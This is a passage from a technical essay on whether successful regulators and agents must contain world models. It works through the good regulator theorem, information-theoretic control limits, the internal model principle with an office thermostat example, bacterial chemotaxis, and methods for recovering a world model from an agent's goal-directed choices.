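A room thermostat doesn't fit the theorem well either, because it responds to the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not to the weather. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation. They compare it to a center in a cow's brain that makes the body produce more heat once the blood has cooled. Normally the cow's skin detects cold air first, so the cow can respond before its blood cools. They consider error control primitive because the outcome has to vary before the regulator can respond. They claim the theorem covers error control too, but a reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) objected that thermostats, and control systems in general, fall outside it. The internal model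 principle, a later result in control theory, deals with feedback over time.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state S. The regulator tries to maximize its expected payoff. Its best response depends only on the posterior, which is the probability of each state S given X. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same responses are optimal for both. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it worked out the posterior and chose its response from that alone.

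But a regulator that looks up each observation in a table could behave identically. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which proves a similar result for entropy, describes all of these theorems as behavioral. They restrict how a regulator's responses relate to its observations but don't determine its internal structure.

To reach a conclusion about the inside of the regulator, Wentworth has the information arrive in two rounds. The regulator observes X and stores something about it, M. Later it receives Y, which determines what task it faces, and it has to choose a response using only M and Y. He needs four conditions:

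- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Information arrives in more than one round, so the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as it can without making any decision worse.
- The tasks are varied enough. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, there is at least one task for which the best response differs.

Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the posterior on S, in the sense that two observations leave the same M exactly when they lead to the same posterior. The argument has two halves. If the posteriors differ, some task requires different responses. A regulator with the same M in both cases would respond in the same way and get at least one of them wrong, so an optimal regulator must have a different M. If the posteriors are the same, every task has the same best response in both cases. Storing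 a difference would then be a waste, so M must be the same. (Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal strategy, to keep the proof simple.)

We can try this on a version of the delivery robot that looks for the recipient in the lobby and learns at the junction what kind of parcel it is carrying. With an ordinary parcel, it scores 1 for finding her and 0 otherwise. With a fragile parcel, a wrong turn costs 3 points, but the robot can also wait and score 0. If it turns toward a side where she is with probability *p*, its expected score for a fragile parcel is

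*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

so it should turn only if *p* is above 75%.

| What the robot detects in the lobby | Probability she is on the left | Ordinary parcel | Fragile parcel | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sees her go left | 90% | Left | Left | A |
| It hears her go left | 90% | Left | Left | A |
| It hears a faint noise on the left | 60% | Left | Wait | B |
| It sees her go right | 10% | Right | Right | C |

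If all parcels were ordinary, the robot could treat A and B as the same, and its memory wouldn't show whether it had been 90% or 60% sure. That difference matters when a parcel is fragile. Whatever the parcel, the robot doesn't need to remember whether it saw or heard her, so it forgets this if it has to save memory.

Wentworth's result comes closest of those in this section to establishing knowledge in the sense of the general form. M is an internal state that the robot uses to select its action, and success depends on M. The first half of the argument doesn't depend on storage being costly. A robot that stored everything it saw and heard would have more in its memory than the posterior, but an investigator could still work out the posterior from that memory.

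The other conditions are harder to drop. A robot that could look for the recipient again at the junction wouldn't have to remember anything about her. A robot that is very good but not optimal might confuse A with B if it seldom carries fragile parcels. Even an optimal robot could get A, B and C from a table its designer wrote, without calculating any probabilities. Wentworth's argument is a reason to expect that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. One reader took it to show that they will, but it doesn't prove this, because real networks are neither perfectly optimal nor perfectly economical.

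### How many bits good control requires

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a result that doesn't require the controller to be optimal. They compare open-loop controllers, which act without any information about the system's state, with closed-loop controllers, which observe it first. Let S be the system's state before the controller acts, S′ its state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which determines what it does. Then

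H(S) − H(S′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(S; C).

The left side is the drop in entropy. ΔH_open is the largest drop any open-loop controller could achieve, and I(S; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller. Each bit the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

In a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd analyze control by taking each state of the controller separately, which leads to a short proof. Take all the occasions when the controller is in the same state *c*. On these occasions it does the same thing whatever S is, so it can't do better than an open-loop controller. On average, then,

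H(S′|C) ≥ H(S|C) − ΔH_open,

where H(S|C) is the entropy that remains once we know C. H(S′) can't be lower than H(S′|C), and H(S) − H(S|C) is the mutual information, so the bound follows. The best open-loop result has to cover every possible starting distribution, because the distribution of S is different for each *c*.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a single bit that a controller can only keep or flip. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without looking at it, the controller can't make it less random, since keeping or flipping a random bit produces another random bit. So ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and keep every 0. The result is always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the controller could also set the bit to 0 directly, it would get the same result without looking, and we couldn't tell from its success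 whether it had observed the bit.

The delivery robot's problem has the same structure. When the recipient is equally likely to be on either side, a robot that turns without information finds her half the time, so the entropy of the outcome is one bit. A robot that finds her on 90% of trips has reduced it to 0.47 bits, so its turns must share at least 0.53 bits with her position. This bound equals the information M carries, and we calculated it from the delivery record alone. But a robot that misses her on 90% of trips gives the same figure. In a building where she is always on the left, there is no entropy to remove, so the bound doesn't require a robot to have any information, even if it delivers every parcel.

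*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, illustrates how loose the bound can be. A computer picks five random bits, and a player guesses them. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the bits it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output |
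|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 0 |

Seeing the first two bits removes only about 0.3 bits of entropy more than guessing with no information does. In this game ΔH_open is one bit, because if the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, a player who always guessed 11111 would reduce the entropy from one bit to zero. A player who sees two bits reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 4.64. That reduction of 0.36 bits is less than ΔH_open, so the bound can't show that the player saw anything. For a player who sees all five bits, the bound shows that they had at least four bits of information.

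A player who sees the whole string but always enters its exact opposite has all five bits and still does worse than someone guessing blindly, much like the delivery robot with an inverted M. The post suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. It compares earplugs, which block sound without any information about it, with noise-canceling headphones, which detect sound and play an inverted wave to cancel it.

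The bound is about a system's current state, but a policy can also carry information about how its environment works. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, in which every possible rule for moving between states is equally likely beforehand. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward gives an observer exactly *n* log *m* bits about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. Writing down the policy's action in each state also takes 20 bits, so all of the policy is informative about the environment. But the policy could still be just a list of responses, as with the fleet of hardwired robots, whose wiring carried information about their buildings.

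### Being a model and having one

For Conant and Ashby, a regulator *is* a model if its behavior mirrors the system's behavior. Virgo and colleagues are more interested in whether it *has* a model, meaning that its internal states stand for beliefs about its environment, and these beliefs change as new information arrives. Conant and Ashby map states of the system to responses of the regulator, while Virgo and colleagues map states of the regulator to beliefs about the system.

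Their proof starts with an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent's internal state changes in response. An observer then specifies two sets:

- The good set contains every combination of an agent state and an environment state that counts as success.
- The regulating set is a part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. It must contain at least one combination.

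The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. For example, the earlier thermostat switches on at 19 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above, with the goal of keeping the room between 18 and 22 °C. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by the same amount when it is off. If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, the system cycles through four combinations of heater state and temperature: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. These four combinations form a regulating set.

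The belief map assigns to each state of the agent all the environment states that are paired with it in the regulating set. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, at 20 or 21 °C. The normative map does the same with the good set, giving the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal.

The beliefs also have to change as a reasonable person's would. Suppose the thermostat is on and believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. After one step of heating, the room should be at 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reads 21 °C, the room must be at 21 °C. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief is that the room is at 20 or 21 °C, which is true but vaguer than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details like this, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that is still possible.

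Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it as having beliefs that update consistently, that are possible to satisfy in at least one of its states, and that always imply that its goal is met. The proof is easy once the definitions are in place, because each part of one description corresponds to a part of the other:

- The agent and environment never leave the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently.
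- The regulating set contains something exactly when at least one belief is possible to satisfy.
- The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when the beliefs imply success.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to many more regulators than Conant and Ashby's does. The agent doesn't need to be optimal or simple, or to observe its environment fully. It can regulate itself instead of its environment, as an animal does with its body temperature. But Virgo and colleagues prove the theorem only for deterministic systems, so it doesn't cover a robot whose sensor fails at random. They say it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

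The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which keeps a door open even though it has a single state, no sensors and no choice of actions. By the theorem, the doorstop has a model of its environment and believes that the environment is in the regulating set. This belief is true and consistent, but it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects. The beliefs that the theorem assigns to a detective would change with the evidence, so they would reflect what the detective knows. Virgo and colleagues would like a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation and keep the rest, but they don't offer one.

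Besides the goal, the observer has to choose where the agent ends and the environment begins, and how the agent is supposed to be reaching the goal. The last choice affects what the agent believes. The thermostat also keeps the room between 18 and 22 °C if the room starts anywhere from 18 to 21 °C with the heater on, or from 19 to 22 °C with the heater off. These eight combinations of temperature and heater state form a larger regulating set. If we use this set, the thermostat believes only that the room is from 18 to 21 °C when the heater is on. Its beliefs are now less precise, even though neither the thermostat nor the room has changed.

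This makes the theorem weak evidence for knowledge. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the belief map is the regulating set "in disguise", so the beliefs redescribe the agent's success without explaining it. The environment can even be imaginary. If a thermostat *would* keep some imaginary room warm, an observer can interpret it as having a model of that room.

### What a record of good control proves

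None of these theorems lets an investigator infer knowledge from good performance alone. Each requires a further condition, and the conclusion depends on what that condition is.

| Result | What the investigator must establish | What follows | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator has access to S, achieves the lowest possible entropy and has no unnecessary randomness | Its response is a function of S | Any internal state, or any variation in the response |
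| Wentworth, one round | The regulator is optimal given its observations and as simple as possible | It acts as if it used the posterior on S | A state that represents the posterior |
| Wentworth, two rounds | The regulator is optimal across varied tasks that it learns about later, and storage is costly | Its stored state is equivalent to the posterior on S | Any calculation behind the stored state |
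| Touchette and Lloyd | Entropy falls by more than any open-loop controller could achieve | The controller shares at least that many extra bits with S | Success at the intended goal |
| Virgo and colleagues | The agent and environment can stay in the good set forever | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to the agent | Beliefs that change with the evidence |

Wentworth's conditions also suggest an experiment. An investigator can show a system something, take it away, and only then reveal which of several tasks the system has to do. If the system does well at all of them, it must have stored what it saw in some form, provided the tasks need that information and the system can't get it elsewhere. The investigator can then look for the stored state and scramble it. Richens and colleagues also rely on many tasks, but they don't require the system to be perfect.

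## The internal model principle and what cancelling a disturbance proves

Unlike the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle covers controllers whose only input is their own error. Francis and Wonham (1975) proved it in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, for controllers that hold a quantity at a target while outside disturbances push it away. Suppose such a controller removes all lasting error for a whole class of disturbances, and still does so if the system it controls changes slightly. Then the controller must respond to the quantity it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. The principle seems to let an investigator learn what is inside a controller from how well it performs.

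### How a memory comes to equal the disturbance

Suppose an office should be at 20 °C, which is also the temperature outside. Let *x* be how many degrees too warm the office is, and *x*′ how fast *x* changes per hour. Then

*x*′ = −*x* + *u* + *d*,

where −*x* is the effect of heat leaking through the walls, *u* is the effect of the heating or cooling, and *d* is the disturbance. The office's computers warm it by 5 degrees an hour, so *d* = 5. Control engineers call the system under control, here the office, the plant.

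The simplest controller cools in proportion to the error, with *u* = −4*x*. The equation becomes *x*′ = −5*x* + 5, and the temperature settles at *x* = 1. The office stays one degree too warm because the controller cools only when there is an error. A stronger response makes the error smaller but can't remove it.

Now give the controller a memory, *z*, that adds up the error over time:

*z*′ = *kx*, *u* = −4*x* − *z*,

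where *k* is positive. The memory rises while the office is too warm and falls while it is too cold, so it stops changing only when *x* = 0. The office stays at that temperature only if *z* cancels *d*, so *z* = 5. Engineers call this integral control, because *z* is built from the integral of the error. The table shows what happens with *k* = 6 if someone switches on the memory after the first controller has settled.

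| Hours since the memory was switched on | Error *x* | Memory *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.98 |

The controller has no sensor for *d*, but one of its internal states has come to equal it.

The principle requires the controller to contain a copy of the rule that the disturbance follows. In the office, the disturbance follows the rule *d*′ = 0, and the memory follows the same rule, *z*′ = 0, when the error is zero. More generally, let the disturbances come from a process *w*′ = S*w*, where *w* is a list of numbers and the matrix S determines how they change. Let the controller's memory follow *z*′ = G*z* + H*e*, where *e* is the error. Then G must contain a copy of S for each quantity the controller regulates. In the office, S and G are both 0, and H is *k*.

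Once the error is zero and stays there, the controller receives the same input whatever the disturbance is. It still has to cancel the disturbance, so it must generate the cancelling signal itself.

A stored sum cannot fully cancel a disturbance that varies as a sine wave. Suppose sunlight and cold nights push the office's temperature up and down by as much as 5 degrees an hour over each day. With *k* = 6, *z* always lags slightly behind the disturbance, and the temperature keeps swinging by about 0.2 °C either way. Removing this error takes an oscillator, such as two stored numbers that drive each other and keep swinging with a 24-hour period when the error is zero. Feedback adjusts the size and timing of the oscillator's swings, but an engineer has to build in the period.

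Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen describe the principle as holding in both directions, so that an error feedback controller that keeps the loop stable regulates robustly if and only if it contains the internal model. They split such a controller into the model and a part that stabilizes the loop. In the office example, *z* is the model, and −4*x* helps the temperature settle.

### Doing without the assumptions

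Wonham (2018) separates two claims. The first is that a controller with error feedback and perfect regulation must have an internal model. The second is that perfect regulation that survives small changes requires both error feedback and an internal model. The original proof also assumes a linear system, in which effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes. If we drop any of these conditions, a controller without *z* can succeed, at least while nothing changes.

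| Condition dropped | Controller without *z* | Error in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect regulation | *u* = −99*x* | 0.05 °C |
| Error feedback | *u* = −*d*, using a sensor that measures *d* | None, but 1 °C if the cooler delivers only 80% of what the controller asks for |
| Robustness | *u* = −4*x* − 5 | None, but 0.24 °C if the cooler delivers only 80% |
| Linearity | Cool by 10 if *x* is above 0, heat by 10 if it is below | None, if the controller could switch infinitely fast |

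With the weakened cooler, the controller with the memory still brings the error to zero, because its memory climbs to 6.25, and 80% of 6.25 is 5. The controller with a preset 5 can't make this adjustment. Its 5 could be called a model of an office whose computers and cooler never change, but only in the sense that a rule of always turning left is a model of a building where everyone is on the left.

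*Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (Hepburn and Wonham, 1984) extended the principle to nonlinear systems in which the error drives the controller, tracking becomes perfect in the limit, and a further observability condition holds. But the result covers only smooth systems, so it doesn't apply to the controller that switches abruptly between heating and cooling.

Robustness is also limited to the types of change that Francis and Wonham allow. The controller can't correct for a thermometer that reads one degree too high, just as a thermostat can't correct for a warped strip, so the office stays at 19 °C and *z* settles at 6.

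### Bacteria that adapt

Biologists have found integral control in chemotaxis, which is how bacteria swim toward food and away from poisons. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. When its receptors bind more of an attractive chemical, their activity falls and the cell tumbles less. If the concentration then stays the same, the activity returns to its resting level, which is called perfect adaptation. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that this adaptation results from integral feedback.

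The stored sum is a chemical one. An enzyme called CheR attaches small tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. In a simple model, CheR adds tags at a constant rate *r*, and CheB removes them at a rate *ba* that is proportional to the receptors' activity *a*. The number of tags, *m*, then changes according to

*m*′ = *r* − *ba*,

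so it stops changing only when *a* = *r*/*b*. This resting activity doesn't depend on how much of the chemical surrounds the cell. The number of tags does, because a higher concentration takes more tags to cancel. So *m* plays the part of *z*, and the concentration plays the part of *d*.

Constant activity does not in itself help a bacterium, though. The tags change slowly, so *m* reflects the concentration a short time ago, while the receptors respond to the concentration now. The receptors' activity so depends on whether the concentration is rising or falling, which is what the cell needs to find food. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests viewing perfect adaptation as a by-product of this comparison over time. Relative to the goal of finding food, *m* is a good candidate for knowledge of the recent concentration, because a cell with scrambled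 tags would often keep swimming in the wrong direction.

Adaptation alone doesn't show that a system uses integral feedback, however. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions systems that adapt through an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a signal raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* argues that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them. In that case, the principle gives little reason to infer an internal model, because a strong response like *u* = −99*x* is also nearly perfect. A swimming cell also keeps changing what it will sense next. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that this can keep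 the cell's receptors away from the resting state, which is where perfect adaptation is defined.

### Beliefs that ignore the evidence

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* whether a model in the control theorist's sense has anything to do with beliefs. They use an abstract version of the principle in which time passes in steps and nothing is random. *Distilling the internal model principle part II* gives a simple example. A target moves around a ring of squares, one square to the right at each step. A pursuer waits until the target reaches its square, then also moves one square per step.

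Baltieri and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the principle:

1. The world consists of a controller, a plant and an environment that neither of them affects.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

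The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole settled system, including itself. "Models" means that each state of the system corresponds to a state of the controller, and that this correspondence still holds after both advance one step. Adding the fourth assumption gives the traditional conclusion that the controller models the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to justify, and note that the third fails for a controller that has to keep reacting to noise, as many real ones do.

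Baltieri and colleagues then reverse the correspondence to give each state of the controller a belief about the environment, much like the belief map of Virgo and colleagues. When the pursuer is on square 3, it "believes" that the target is on square 3. If the target also changed color on every lap, the pursuer would believe that the target is on square 3 in one color or the other. One step later, its belief is about square 4. They prove that these beliefs change consistently with a form of Bayesian updating that uses possibilities instead of probabilities.

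It is a peculiar form of reasoning, though, because no observation ever affects it. In the office, this is true of the controller only after *z* has reached 5. In the hours before, the error was correcting *z*, and that part of the process looks most like learning from evidence.

### Clocks and rocks

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, asks whether the principle could help prove that anything good at steering the world toward a goal must contain a world model. It concludes that the principle needs a lot of work first. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, are models of each other in the abstract principle's sense, because each lets us predict the other. But if someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before.

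The post also retells an example from *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024). High and low waves alternate on a beach, one every hour. The first wave either throws a radioactive rock far up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and the rock stays there permanently. The rock's position shows which kind of wave came first, and its decay shows how many hours have passed. Together they determine whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock qualifies as a model of the waves, although it doesn't control anything.

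The post also complains that the abstract principle covers only the good states, so it doesn't explain how a controller reaches them from bad ones, and that it doesn't account for chance. The principle doesn't even require the controller to act. A reader of an earlier post, *The Internal Model Principle*, suspected that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The reply was that this is about right, and that the interesting part is the claim that real controllers satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

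These objections weaken the abstract version more than Francis and Wonham's original theorem, which is about a feedback loop that returns to zero error after a disturbance, even when the plant changes a little. Neither the clock nor the rock does anything like this.

### Is the memory knowledge of the disturbance?

In the office, *z* satisfies the general form of the action-guidance definition. The goal is zero error, and the consumer is the part of the controller that uses *z* to set the cooling. If someone holds *z* at a fixed value, the office settles at *x* = (5 − *z*)/5. It is 1 °C too warm if *z* is 0 and 0.6 °C too cold if *z* is 8, and the error is zero only if *z* matches the disturbance, at 5. The investigator has to hold *z* fixed because the controller corrects a one-time change. If someone resets *z* to 0 once, the office warms by about 0.7 °C at most and is almost back to 20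 °C three hours later.

The match isn't luck either. If new computers raise *d* to 8, the office warms up and *z* climbs to 8.

Another test is to disconnect the thermometer after the office has settled, so that the controller reads zero error from then on. The controller with the memory keeps cooling, and the office stays at 20 °C for as long as the disturbance stays the same. A controller with *u* = −99*x* stops cooling, and the office warms to 25 °C. Before the test, the office temperatures under the two controllers differed by only 0.05 °C.

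It is less clear that *z* is about the disturbance. With the weakened cooler, *z* settled at 6.25 while *d* was still 5, and the office was at exactly the right temperature. The value of *z* would also settle at 6.25 with a healthy cooler and a disturbance of 6.25, so the controller can't distinguish hotter computers from a failing cooler. The consumer needs *z* to match the amount of cooling to request, which makes that amount the content of *z* on a consumer-based definition. While the cooler works as designed, that amount equals *d*, and an investigator can read the disturbance from *z*.

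Thobani argues that a real model has to make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its behavior. By that standard *z* just about qualifies, since the controller acts as if the disturbance will stay as it is. But *z* contains nothing else about the office. The memory would be 5 whether the heat came from computers, sunlight or a crowd of people. The controller also needs no model of the walls, because any positive *k* eventually brings the error to zero. Baltieri and colleagues' first result, in which the controller models the whole system, adds little here because *x* is always 0 in the settled office, so only the disturbance could differ from one day to another.

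By choosing a stored sum, the engineer built in the rule that the disturbance stays constant. The sum adjusts to cancel a disturbance of 5 without being given that value, but it will not turn into an oscillator, however many hot days and cold nights the controller runs through.

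## Recovering a world model from a policy whose goals are known

The office controller had one goal, and its memory ended up storing one number, the amount of cooling to request. An agent that can pursue many goals has to deal with much more of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that if such an agent is competent enough, anyone who knows its goals can work out from its choices how the environment responds to its actions.

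They compare this with two familiar problems. Each starts with two of the same three things and finds the third.

| Problem | Starts with | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| Model recovery | Policy and goal | World model |

An investigator needs the agent's best policy in several environments to determine its goal fully, and its policy for several goals to determine its world model fully. An investigator who writes the agent's instructions knows its goals, and so doesn't have to infer goals and beliefs together.

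### The setting

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the environment moves to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees its current state and doesn't choose actions at random.

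A world model here is an estimate of P for every combination of state, action and next state. With accurate estimates, someone could simulate the environment under any policy. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

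The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals in it. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent can fall short of the best possible policy, but its failure rate δ limits by how much. If the best policy would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

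### Asking about one door

Suppose the delivery robot's building has a door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an investigator wants to recover this figure from the robot's choices. The investigator gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Push now. Then go to the door, push it ten times, and have it open *at most* *k* times.
- Wait now. Then go to the door, push it ten times, and have it open *more than* *k* times.

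The robot starts somewhere else, so its first action only commits it to one of the alternatives. It has no deadline and can always return to the door, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens. The number of openings follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chances in the table.

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Choice with no failures | Choice with a failure rate of 0.5 |
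|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Wait | Wait |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Wait | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push | Push |

The investigator then follows these steps:

1. Give the robot the goal with *k* = 1 and record only its first action.
2. Raise *k* by one and ask again, until the robot switches from waiting to pushing.
3. Divide the value of *k* at the switch by the number of pushes.
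4. Do the same for every other combination of state, action and next state.

A perfect robot switches at *k* = 7, so the estimate is 7/10. The published pseudocode subtracts half a push before dividing, which would give 0.65. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8.

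The robot's first action reveals which alternative it has chosen, so an observer doesn't need to see the ten pushes. A constant policy can't pass this test, although it can count as a model under Conant and Ashby's theorem. For example, a robot that always waited would fail completely at *k* = 10, since the door can't open more than ten times.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Each push adds two subgoals, which are to push the door and to get a certain result. The first action adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. Let *p* be the true probability, *p̂* the estimate and *D* the depth. Richens and colleagues prove that

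|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*D* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof relies on the number of openings rarely being far from its average, which means a competent agent can't switch far from that average.

For a door that opens half the time and goals of depth 51, or 25 pushes, the error is at most 0.10 at a failure rate of 0 and at most 0.14 at a failure rate of 0.5. At a failure rate of 0.9, the error is still at most 0.10 if the depth is 501. So even an agent that often fails must make choices that closely fit its environment, provided its failure rate stays below 1 on goals that deep.

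The bound is less useful for rare events. If the door opens on 1% of pushes, the error at depth 51 can be 0.02 even for a perfect robot, so the investigator might not be able to tell this door from one that never opens.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to the given depth, but the proof uses only the either-or goals, one for each value of *k*. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on fairly simple tasks could therefore give an agent enough information about its environment to solve many others. That is plausible, but the agent would also have to be able to use the information for them.

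### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. To choose the best action for opening a door at the next step, an agent has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

The proof uses an even simpler case, in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an investigator who sees only the agent's choices can't rule out any value of P. The agent might still have a detailed world model, but it doesn't need one to act optimally.

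The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots could behave intelligently without internal models, because the world is its own best model and they can keep sensing it. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that can handle many long tasks do need internal models. Brooks's idea still holds for agents that only need to work out the next step, such as a Braitenberg vehicle.

### Testing the method

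Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned by taking between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. For each number of steps, the researchers trained 10 agents, each on different random steps.

With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200. With 500 steps, it was 0.171 at depth 10 and never fell below 0.155, even at depth 600.

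All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. The average error also fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst-case error.

But each agent already had an explicit world model, built from its experience, that it used to choose its actions. The algorithm saw only those choices, so the experiment fairly tested whether it could recover a model from them, but not whether agents trained without a model acquire one. The plateau at 0.155 probably reflects errors in the agents' own models. In 500 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times, and longer queries can't correct the resulting errors.

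### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices carry no information about the door. Below that limit, the investigator can look for the point where the agent starts to prefer the other alternative. The guarantee is weaker, though. For a door that opens half the time and 25 pushes, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent can be off by up to 0.18 instead of 0.10.

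The result also holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even when every state looks the same to it. This is because the robot only has to choose correctly, at the start, which number of openings is more likely. It can then wander at random. With no deadline, it will eventually have pushed the door ten times, although it may never find out that it has.

Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if goals rewarded speed. It does fail if goals are defined by what the agent observes instead of the true state. If all states look the same to an agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are. The recovered model therefore depends heavily on how the investigator states the goals.

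The original either-or goals are also extremely complicated when written out in full. With 25 pushes, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sequences of results, and the goal has to list them all. Cifuentes gets by with two sequences per goal. For example, an investigator can ask the robot to choose between having the door stick once and having it open several times in a row:

- It sticks once with probability 0.30 and opens three times in a row with probability 0.34, so a perfect robot chooses three openings.
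- It opens four times in a row with probability only 0.24, so the robot now chooses to have it stick once.

These two choices alone imply that the door opens on between 68% and 72% of pushes. Richens and colleagues used similar queries in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error falls roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n* for sequences of up to *n* pushes.

### Checking that the agent is competent

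The theorem's main premise is harder to establish. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. So one can't keep making the recovered model of such an agent more accurate by assuming the same failure rate at ever greater depths.

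Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. In an experiment, their bound on the error at a depth of 100 was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for that of Richens and colleagues. They also tested an agent in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door at transitions that had passed the check, but often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at transitions that had failed.

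Their procedure needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. Richens and colleagues' algorithm doesn't, but confirming its premise requires much the same information. To calculate the robot's failure rate on the either-or goals, an investigator has to know the best possible chance of success, which depends on how often the door opens. They could find that out by pushing the door themselves.

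Without a check that the agent is competent, the recovered model may be false. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would be competent. For example, a broken robot that always chooses "at most *k* openings" would be choosing perfectly if the door never opened.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant that is more useful for finding out what an agent knows. They assume that the agent's choices do well according to its own world model, whether or not that model is true. The algorithm then recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. An investigator can use it to learn what the robot takes the probability to be, then check that probability against the real door. But this variant can't prove that the agent has a model, because it assumes so from the start.

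### Changing the environment

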